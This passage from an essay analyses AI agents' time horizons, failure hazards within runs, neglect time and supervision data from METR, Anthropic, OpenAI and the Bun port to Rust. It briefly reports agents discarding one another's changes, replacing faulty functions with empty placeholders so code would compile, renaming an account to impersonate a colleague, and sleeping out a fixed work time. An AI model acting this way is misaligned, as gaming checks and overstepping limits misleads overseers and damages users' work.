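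There may also be success rates that an agent never reaches, however short the task. All three curves approach 100 percent as tasks get shorter, but agents sometimes fail trivial tasks. Barry, in METR's note on modelling assumptions, tried a version of the logistic curve that levels off at 99.5 percent. An agent with that ceiling has no 99.9 percent horizon, and the 0.4 seconds in the table would be meaningless. If the ceiling were 98.5 percent, the agent would have no 99 percent horizon either.

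An agent's quoted 99 percent horizon therefore depends mostly on the curve chosen to estimate it. Without knowing the curve and the measurements behind it, a reader can't tell whether "ten minutes" and "seven seconds" describe two very different agents or the same one. A figure from a single curve also needs a much wider margin of error than the one METR publishes for the 50 percent horizon, because METR assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape when it calculates its intervals.

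The choice of curve also matters for forecasts. In *Three hazards under one horizon*, an October 2026 preprint cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that this choice barely affects the trend in 50 percent horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. Mahendrakar compares a constant hazard, a model in which individual steps get worse, and the logistic curve, and treats them as descriptions of different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish the spread of success rates across tasks.

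For the example agent, the choice of curve can change the forecast by almost two years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50 and 80 percent ones. If all of them double every 3.6 months, the agent's 99 percent horizon would reach 12 hours in 22 months with a constant hazard, 40 months with the logistic curve and 45 months with the Weibull. All three forecasts start from the same 50 percent horizon.

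### Are people 99 percent reliable?

Some people would object that 99 percent is an unfair standard, because people don't reach it on long tasks either. METR's data partly support this. Ord estimates from METR's chart of human results that the testers succeeded on about 50 percent of 90-minute tasks and a little over 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. By that measure, their 50 percent horizon was about 90 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's.

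That is possible because METR leaves out the people who failed when it calculates task times. If one tester finishes a task in six hours and three others give up, METR lists it as a six-hour task, even though only a quarter of the testers finished it.

One proposal is to drop fixed success rates and compare agents with these testers directly. An agent's human-relative horizon would be the task length up to which it succeeds more often than people do, which is the point where its success curve crosses theirs. If both curves are logistic, with 50 percent horizons hₐ and hₕ and slopes βₐ and βₕ for the agent and the humans, they cross at a length t where

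ln(t) = (βₐ ln(hₐ) − βₕ ln(hₕ)) / (βₐ − βₕ)

For GPT-5 this gives about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50 percent horizon at the time. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones, because the testers' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the model's slope was almost the same as the human one and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The proposal warns against taking the figure literally. It also recalculates the horizon on the assumption that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, and gets 36 minutes. Because one assumption about the human testers changes the result this much, the measure can't yet show whether an agent is as reliable as a person. It can also give an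 agent a longer horizon for failing easy tasks, since those failures flatten its curve, which can then cross the human one much later.

The human success rates are weak evidence of what people can do. Most of METR's testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but METR had told them to work fast on unfamiliar projects. Someone told to work fast may well skip the extra checks that a careful employee would make before submitting an answer. According to METR's note, testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates. Testers also had an eight-hour limit, according to a review of the study by Kwa and colleagues. On the longest tasks, that limit could make people fail when they would have succeeded with more time.

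The human curve also combines many people, while each agent has its own curve. Ord points out that this alone could explain why human success falls so slowly. If some testers are much better than others, the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks. The average success rate then declines more slowly than a constant hazard would predict, even if each person's hazard is constant.

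The fitted human curve gives absurd results for very short tasks. With Hamilton's κ of 0.37 and a 50 percent horizon of 90 minutes, the Weibull formula puts the human 99 percent horizon at about 0.06 seconds, less time than it takes to read a word. Barry cites research on human reliability that suggests people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100, which would put their real 99 percent horizon at a few seconds or more. Since the extrapolation fails this badly for people, there is little reason to trust it for agents.

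People are unreliable on long tasks, which is a good argument against requiring 99 percent success before calling an agent as capable as a person. It is a weaker guide to whether anyone can leave the agent's work unchecked. An employer who gives someone a task that takes days can usually see drafts, answer questions and have a colleague review the result, so that person doesn't need to get everything right at the first attempt. METR's testers had no such help, and their success rate of little more than 20 percent on 12-hour tasks suggests how much people can depend on that help.

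## Whether failure builds up during a run

A checkpoint lets a user review an agent's unfinished work and catch mistakes. How much this helps depends on how the agent fails. Suppose an agent completes half of its four-hour tasks. The tasks it failed may have gone wrong at any point, or the agent may never have been able to do them.

In the simplest case, the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of the task. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a four-hour task then has a 71 percent chance of getting through each two-hour half without a fatal mistake (0.71 × 0.71 is about one half). If a person inspects the work halfway and repairs any mistakes, only mistakes in the last two hours can spoil the result, so the success rate rises from 50 to 71 percent. Because the risk is constant, it makes sense to space the checks evenly.

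The risk may instead fall as the agent makes progress, perhaps because most fatal mistakes come from misreading the task or choosing a bad plan. Early checks are then the most useful, and the user can leave the agent alone for longer afterwards. Restarting adds risk because it sends the agent back to the stage where it is most likely to fail.

If mistakes lead to further mistakes, the risk of failure rises during the run, so the fourth hour is more dangerous than the first. Shorter unsupervised spans help as long as the person checking removes the mistakes each time and doesn't just note them.

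The agent may also be able to do half of these tasks and unable to do the rest, however often it tries. In that case, checks save time by ending hopeless runs early, but they raise the success rate only if the user does the hard part. The user gains more by working out beforehand which tasks the agent can do.

### A falling risk or a mixture of tasks

In February 2026, Ord concluded from Hamilton's Weibull fits that an agent's hazard rate declines as a task goes on. Ord notes that κ, which sets the curve's shape, stayed at around 0.6 as models improved. He attributes the improvement to a change in the curve's other parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same proportion throughout the task. A low κ would explain the wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, but Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for other agents, a mismatch Ord suspected was due to noise in the data.

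METR compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. It does not measure an agent's risk of failure at minute 10 and again at minute 200 of the same task, so Hamilton's curves cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling hazard.

A hypothetical agent has a constant 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50 percent chance in each hour of a hard one. It starts 100 long tasks of each kind, and the table shows how many are expected to still be on track over time.

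| Hours worked | Easy tasks on track | Hard tasks on track | Share of these that fail in the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 30% |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 24% |
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 19% |
| 4 | 66 | 6 | 13% |
| 8 | 43 | fewer than 1 | 10% |

The risk for the group falls by two thirds because the agent fails the hard tasks first, leaving mostly easy ones. If an evaluator gave this agent tasks of various lengths, half easy and half hard, it would succeed at 70 percent of the one-hour tasks and 22 percent of the eight-hour ones. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.70. That is within Hamilton's range for leading models, although no task in the example has a falling hazard.

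The two explanations lead to the same choice in some decisions. If a person checks this agent after four hours and finds the work sound, there is a 91 percent chance that the task is easy, so waiting longer before the next check is reasonable. It would also be reasonable if the hazard really fell during the run. But the explanations differ on the effect of a restart. If the hazard falls during a run, a restart brings back the high initial risk. In the mixture, a restart doesn't change the hourly risk, which depends only on whether the task is easy or hard.

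### Running the same task twice

The ambiguity extends well beyond this example. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proves that whenever METR's success curve has a slope of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced it exactly. METR's published horizons for o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all imply a slope below 1. A steeper curve can rule out a falling hazard under Zhao's assumptions, but no curve of this type can rule out a rising one. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore would not settle whether failure builds up during a run.

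Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the agent should succeed on both one-hour runs as often as it succeeds on the single two-hour run. In the mixture above, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 81 percent of the time if the task is easy and 25 percent if it is hard. The average is 53 percent, the same as the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task.

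If the hazard is constant, two successes on tasks half as long are as likely as one success on the original task. If the hazard rises during a task, the shorter tasks can be more than half as long, because both runs avoid the dangerous later part. If the hazard falls, they must be less than half as long. Zhao estimates 1/k, where 2^(1/k) is the factor by which the task must be shortened. A 1/k of 1 means the hazard is constant, a lower value means it rises, and a higher value means it falls.

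Zhao estimated 1/k from METR's public records of individual runs, for 32 models on TH1.0 and 20 on TH1.1. No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard, though this alone doesn't rule one out, because many of the intervals are wide. But for the strongest models, those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1. The table counts these models.

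| Runs and tasks compared | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with human timings | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row compares only runs from different batches, separated by at least an hour, to avoid counting runs that failed together for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR launches several runs at once and a server has a fault, they may all fail, which makes repeated runs more alike and can be mistaken for a rising hazard. For GPT-5 on TH1.0, Zhao's estimate from pairs in different batches is 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At 0.30, a task would have to be only 1.2 times shorter for GPT-5 to be as likely to succeed in both of two runs as it was to succeed in a single run at the original length. For Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, the estimate is 0.57, and the interval,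 from 0.28 to 1.05, just includes 1, the value for a constant hazard.

The last row is the most worrying. On the newer suite, the evidence for a rise disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing, and also when Zhao uses only tasks whose times METR estimated. One possible reason is that the two groups differ and their proportions vary with task length, which can bias the combined result. Errors in the human times could also explain it, but Zhao could not confirm either explanation.

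The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data can't confirm the second assumption, because no task appears at two lengths. Without that assumption, a low 1/k means only that failure becomes likely faster than human time increases, perhaps because long tasks contain harder problems. Human minutes may also be a poor measure of an agent's exposure to risk. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty levels off between about two and 30 minutes, which should not happen if every minute added a chance of failure.

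Zhao's preprint is from November 2026. AI assistants did much of its mathematics and coding, which Zhao reports checking personally. Its stronger conclusion is that neither the success curve nor the repeated runs show that agents become safer as they work. The evidence that the risk of failure rises during a run is weaker, partly because evaluators would also see a low 1/k if agents simply could or could not do each task. In the extreme case, where an agent always or never solves a given task, two successes are exactly as common as one and 1/k is zero.

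### How often repeated runs agree

Repeated runs of the same task agree far more often than they would if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. According to METR's figures, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed at about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If each of six runs had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3 percent of tasks.

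The gap is smaller in Nguyen and Fithian's comparison (83 percent agreement against about 60 percent expected) because it covers tasks of all lengths. Many of these tasks are so much shorter or longer than an agent's horizon that even independent runs would usually agree, which raises the expected figure.

In *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría used the same records to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. This length was on average 2.33 times shorter than the agent's ordinary 50 percent horizon on TH1.0, and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. It would be four times shorter if the hazard were constant, and no shorter if each agent either always or never solved a given task. At the average ratio, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have an even chance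 of four straight successes on tasks of about five hours.

Merlet Echavarría treats this as a measure of reliability and makes no claim about when failures happen. In Zhao's terms, the ratios correspond to a 1/k of about 0.6, so in both analyses repeated runs are more consistent than they would be under a constant hazard. Both analyses use the same data, so neither independently confirms the other.

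Getting the same result in every run doesn't prove that an agent can or can't do a task. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success will succeed in all six runs 53 percent of the time, so the tasks that METR counts as "always" completed include some with a real risk of failure. An agent that fails in every run may be failing late each time, and it could then succeed if a person helped at the difficult point.

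### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Experiments that score every step can test directly whether errors compound. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

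All but the two smallest models performed the first step almost perfectly. A model with a steady 99 percent accuracy per step would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Yet the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately, so that a correct addition to an already wrong total counted as correct. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the history accounted for part of the decline. Accuracy dropped further as they put in more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are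 trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Larger models had the same problem, but thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were largely free of it. In a version of the test where the model received all the words at once, GPT-5 with thinking completed more than 2,100 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the strongest models in METR's TH1.0 data, are thinking models, so simple self-conditioning probably doesn't explain their failures on long tasks. Adding numbers is also very different from debugging a program, where an agent can compound an early mistake by building sound work on a false assumption.

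*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) reports a similar decline in tasks with more varied steps. Mittal analysed 10,664 runs by nine models that had to track account balances, follow a changing variable, edit a string of text or trace a hidden chain of links. In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. These figures don't show that the hazard rises during a run, as Mittal concludes, because accuracy would also fall with a constant hazard. An agent that gets a balance wrong early on will keep reporting wrong balances even if it makes no new mistake.

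The chain task allows a better test, because Mittal ran it at several lengths. At each step, the agent uses a tool to inspect one link, which reveals the next. If the risk of failure per step is constant, the success rate over 16 steps should be the square of the rate over eight. The table makes this comparison for the three models that did best over eight steps.

| Model | Success over 8 steps | Expected over 16 steps | Measured over 16 steps |
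|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |

All three models did worse than a constant risk of failure predicts. A mixture of easy and hard chains can't explain the shortfall, since it would raise the expected success rates. Every rate in Mittal's results for this task is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each. Even with so few runs, the gaps for the first two models are too large to be likely by chance. Two weaker models succeeded more often over 16 steps than over 8, which no hazard rate can explain.

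The sudden drop may also reflect a limit on how long a chain a model can follow, even if one mistake doesn't lead to another. Across all four kinds of task, a constant risk per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and most of the other eight showed a similar sudden drop. The tasks are artificial, and the models are well behind the best current agents.

One of Mittal's projections is also hard to follow. It gives a 42 percent chance of completing eight steps at an average per-step reliability of 61 percent, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent. Mittal may have averaged the projected success rates of different models and tasks. If so, the slow decline in the projections, from 42 percent at eight steps to 24 percent at 100, would be another case where mixing different success rates makes the hazard appear to fall.

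Sinha and colleagues found that models without thinking worked more accurately after an error-free history, so a person at a checkpoint has reason to remove mistakes from the record before the agent continues. But when Mittal shortened the record that agents could see, success fell more steeply with the number of steps. Correcting the history is therefore probably safer than replacing it with a brief summary.

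### Where the first fatal mistake occurs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The median position of that mistake was 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67 percent of the run's length.

One of their examples is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then waited 81 turns for a reply, until the run ended. A person who checked at almost any point could have stopped the agent, but would have had to correct its decision near the start to prevent the failure.

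The early position of these mistakes is weaker evidence for early checks and a falling hazard than it seems. With a constant hazard and a 50 percent success rate, the median fatal mistake in failed runs would come 42 percent of the way through. With the same constant hazard, it would come at 18 percent if the agents failed about 98 percent of their tasks. So the risk may be concentrated at the start, or the tasks may have been very hard for these agents. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so we can't tell which from their data. They also had Claude annotate the runs and told it to find the earliest candidate, which tends to favor early mistakes.

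Finding a mistake is only part of the repair. According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Finding the mistake and rewinding such a run helps little unless someone also changes the plan or policy.

### Sorting tasks before a run

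Because so many tasks have the same outcome in every run, a user can often estimate whether the agent will succeed before it starts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only features of the task. It scored 0.841 on a collection of real software issues, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that it would rate a task the agent completed as more promising than one it failed 84 percent of the time.

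Such a predictor can help decide which tasks to give an agent, but it can't detect whether a particular run is going wrong. According to the paper, software that monitors agents may appear in tests to detect failing runs when it has only learned to recognize hard tasks. It would then be little use for deciding when to interrupt a run.

Monitoring matters most for tasks that an agent completes only sometimes. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes these mixed results to small random choices that lead some runs away from the usual route to a solution. The further a run drifts, the less likely it is to recover, which favours stopping it early and trying again. Such tasks can be common. In AI as Normal Technology's *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, researchers ran tasks from a general assistant benchmark and a customer service simulation five times each, with reworded instructions.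 Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. Over 18 months, their accuracy had improved substantially but their reliability only modestly.

If a job recurs, the user can find out which kind of job it is by closely watching a few trial runs. If the agent fails every time, it needs help with the hard part or a different job. If the results are mixed, early checks and second attempts are likely to help. If it succeeds every time, the user can lengthen the unsupervised spans, but only gradually, because six successes in six runs are still consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 61 percent.

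## Task length is not running time

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, as METR says explicitly in its FAQ. The two are easy to confuse because METR reports horizons in hours, and people usually measure how long they leave an agent alone by the clock.

The 12 hours are how long a person would need for the task, and an agent may need much less time. The horizon predicts only whether the finished work will pass. An agent's work can pass even if the agent broke something and repaired it, or did something its user would have stopped.

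SmarterX's *AI Just Crossed a Major Threshold for Autonomous Work (And It's Accelerating)* shows how easy it is to mix up the two meanings of "hours". It asks how long a model can work on a complex task "before it needs human help", and gives METR's figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The article correctly describes this as 320 minutes of human work, but the question is about how long the model can run. It also leaves out the 50 percent success rate. The model needs help on about half of tasks that long, and may need it at any point.

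In a passage it attributes to the consulting firm McKinsey, the newsletter The Scaffold says that AI can "reliably complete" tasks of roughly two hours and projects "four days of work without supervision by 2027". The passage's growth rates match METR's, but METR's headline figures don't measure reliable completion or unsupervised work.

### From human hours to clock hours

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they succeed at. They take fewer actions because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less information. Many also write code much faster.

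If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that would take a person 12 hours in three hours. A user who checks on it every hour lets it do four hours' worth of human work between checks. The table gives the same conversion for other speeds.

| Agent's speed compared with a person | Clock time for a 12-hour task | Human hours of work between hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 24 h | 0.5 |
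| Equally fast | 12 h | 1 |
| Four times as fast | 3 h | 4 |
| Ten times as fast | 1 h 12 min | 10 |

If left alone for 12 clock hours, the agent in the second-to-last row has time for work that would take a human 48 hours. A single task that long would be four times the agent's 50 percent horizon. Under METR's formula, the agent's chance of success would be 20 percent if the success curve has a slope of 1, and 30 percent if the slope is 0.6.

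METR doesn't publish a general factor for converting task length to running time, because running time varies greatly with the company that hosts the model and the agent's exact setup. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as the regular version. The model is the same, so its horizon should be too, but a user who checks every hour will have more work to inspect each time.

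A factor based on successful runs could also mislead someone deciding when to check on an agent, because they don't yet know whether the run will succeed. A failing agent might give up after ten minutes or continue for hours without making progress.

Waiting for computation makes it even harder to predict running time from task length. Suppose a task takes a person 12 hours, eight of them spent waiting for a program to finish, and the agent does everything else four times as fast. The agent needs one hour for the work and eight for the wait, so it finishes in nine hours, only a third faster than a person. If the work comes first and someone checks on the agent every hour, the first check covers all the decisions from four human hours of work, and the next eight checks have no new decisions to review.

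Sixty-four agents running in parallel, each four times as fast as a person, could do 256 human hours of work in one clock hour. Whoever checks their output would then have 256 human hours of work to inspect. The agents still wouldn't have a 256-hour horizon, because a horizon refers to what METR calls "serial human labor", in which each step depends on earlier ones.

An agent can also run for a long time without doing anything difficult. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers kept agents going for tens of hours, some with no task except to do whatever they wanted. Whenever an agent tried to stop, the software sent it a message asking it to continue. The researchers also restarted the session every hour, because otherwise the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. An agent told to work for a fixed time may simply sleep until the time is up. *AgentTime*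 (2026), a test of whether agents can estimate and control their running time, has a separate category for agents that do this.

### How long people leave agents alone

The best public data on actual use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic measured each turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. This 1-in-1,000 threshold rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly.

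The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause, and suggests that experienced users also came to trust the agent with more ambitious work. It concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It points to METR's time-horizon estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

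Whether people give models too little freedom depends on the success rate they need. If an agent works at four times human speed, a 42-minute turn would contain 168 minutes of human work. That is well within Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon but about six times its 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. If these turns were single tasks, the users who gave the agent the most freedom were already assigning work well beyond its 80 percent horizon. The median turn, at about three minutes of human work, was far below both horizons, but many users may have had only small jobs to do.

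Users may also supervise the agent during a turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the user may inspect the work several times in one turn. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned these approvals off in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, and new users in 5 percent. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. If so, a person was watching throughout some of the longest turns.

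On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In Anthropic's sample of these stops, it most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). A user who makes such choices and provides the technical context beforehand could probably leave the same model alone for longer, with no change in its time horizon.

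These figures predate the strongest current models and cover only interactive use of one company's product. They show how long people left agents working in early 2026, which may be longer or shorter than was wise.

### The 11-day port of Bun

Some projects keep agents running for much longer. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes 11 days of continuous work by up to 64 copies of Claude at once, which wrote more than a million lines of code. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports a cost of roughly $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

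Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main translation, several agents began to set aside or discard one another's unsaved changes, and Sumner had to ban the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Stopping this took a new instruction and a few hours.

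Sumner had also divided the work into small pieces. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then the tests that the new version failed. Bun's existing tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could check the Rust version too. Willison (2026) calls this "a crucial enabling factor" for the project.

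Suppose an agent translates each file correctly 99 percent of the time. Without tests, its chance of getting all 1,448 right would be about one in two million. With tests that expose every mistake, it would have about 14 faulty files to repair. A project like this can therefore run for days even if the agent's time horizon is no longer than the time needed for one file, provided that the agent can repair the files that fail. Most of the port consisted of many short tasks, which METR would not count as one long task.

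Some of the port was harder to divide. The agents had to split the code into about 100 packages with no circular dependencies, which required a view of the whole program. So the port doesn't show that Fable 5 has a short horizon either. To find out whether its horizon extends to a project this large, an evaluator would have to give it the whole job without Sumner's plan or corrections, and repeat this with other projects.

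The port also shows that a single speed factor can fail badly, because most of the gain came from the number of agents. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. If that means three engineers working 2,000 hours each, the agents did 6,000 hours of human work in 264 hours, or about 23 hours of human work per hour. If all 64 agents were running throughout, each did less than half an hour of human work per hour, partly because they spent so much effort reviewing and redoing one another's work.

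The pace was also uneven. On 6 May the agents saved 695 sets of changes between 10 and 11 a.m., but only three between 1 and 2 p.m. Sumner blames this on a disk that was too slow and could freeze for minutes at a time. Someone who checked every hour would have had hundreds of changes to read at some checks and almost none at others.

### Neglect time

Robotics researchers use a measure called neglect time to estimate how long a robot can work unsupervised, a question that people mistakenly use time horizons to answer for AI agents. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. It is measured in clock time and depends on how well the robot works while unattended.

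To measure it, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished instructing a robot, the software locked them out of it for 5 to 60 seconds while they steered a second robot or did arithmetic. The researchers calculated performance at each moment as the robot's progress towards its goal, divided by the most it could have made at top speed. A robot moving away from its goal scored below zero.

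Researchers compared three ways of controlling a robot: steering it with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, and giving it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect in a moderately complex maze, the robot with a series of points was still performing at about 40 percent of its capacity, while the other two were at or near zero. For someone who needs 40 percent, the neglect time of the robot with a series of points was therefore about 30 seconds in that maze. A higher threshold or a more cluttered maze would shorten it.

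The advantage was less clear in a real building, where eight students played Tetris while neglecting a real robot. The robot with a series of points still coped better with neglect, but it performed worse at its peak than the robot that took instructions one junction at a time. This was partly because its estimate of its own position was imprecise, so it sometimes headed for the wrong place.

A long neglect time doesn't always mean a better robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, a software agent that runs at half speed does half as much unchecked work in an hour but makes no fewer mistakes per task.

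No standard measure of neglect time exists for software agents, but a similar experiment could produce one. Developers would hand real jobs to an agent, and researchers would randomly assign each developer to wait five minutes, half an hour or two hours before being allowed to look again. They would then record how much of the work was usable and how long it took to fix. Random assignment matters because people normally leave an agent alone longest on the jobs they trust it with, so data from ordinary use, such as Anthropic's, can make long absences look safer than they are.

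The hardest part would be scoring unfinished work. A maze has a shortest path, so a researcher can calculate how far a robot has to go, but even that can mislead. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that rapidly approaches its target while driving into a dead end. The placeholders in Bun similarly reduced the number of compiler errors without bringing the program closer to working. Expert reviewers could catch this, but they would make the experiment slow and expensive.

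Researchers would also have to distinguish agents that stop from agents that continue incorrectly. An agent that waits for an answer delays its user, while one that guesses may leave hours of work to undo. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available and supervises several agents. In the model, an agent that has asked a question can continue with the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. Continuing this way could lengthen the agent's neglect time even if it couldn't do harder tasks than before.

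The experiment would also have to measure the demands on the user. Crandall and colleagues pair neglect time with interaction time, the time a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. This includes time spent working out what the robot has been doing, during which its performance may keep falling. Users of software agents face a similar problem. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tend either to switch to other activities while they wait, which can fragment their attention, or to watch the agent and wonder whether they are wasting their time.

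The largest number of similar, independent robots that one person can manage is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one. If an agent can be left for 60 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, the limit is five. Better agents may not raise this limit by much. METR warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and that each failure will take more human work to fix. If both times doubled, to 120 and 30 minutes, one person could still manage only five agents.

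## How horizons shrink on real work

METR measures horizons on tasks that a program can score. Both horizons are much shorter on the work that people actually give to agents. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks in October 2026 imply a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. On METR's tasks, the strongest agents have a 50 percent horizon of around 40 hours and an 80 percent horizon of perhaps seven to ten hours. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI and METR time tasks differently.

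### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed public figures are in the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. It estimates the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers use the agents heavily despite these failure rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article about the study on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer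 was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful to researchers who check their output.

Success rates varied more with the kind of work than with its length. In October, the rate was 11 percentage points lower for the longer band of tasks than for the shorter one, while the highest and lowest rates by kind of work in the next table are 54 points apart. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT, and the others from OpenAI.

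| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates for broader categories of work between August and October. Agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks, 58 percent of analysis tasks and 43 percent of research infrastructure tasks.

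An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company judged tasks. An AI system, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, assessed whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people where it can. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a true outcome, and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

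That edition covered January to July and counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in. Over the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November headline figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and Ramez Naam reports that OpenAI also updated its methodology, so the figures from the two editions are not directly comparable.

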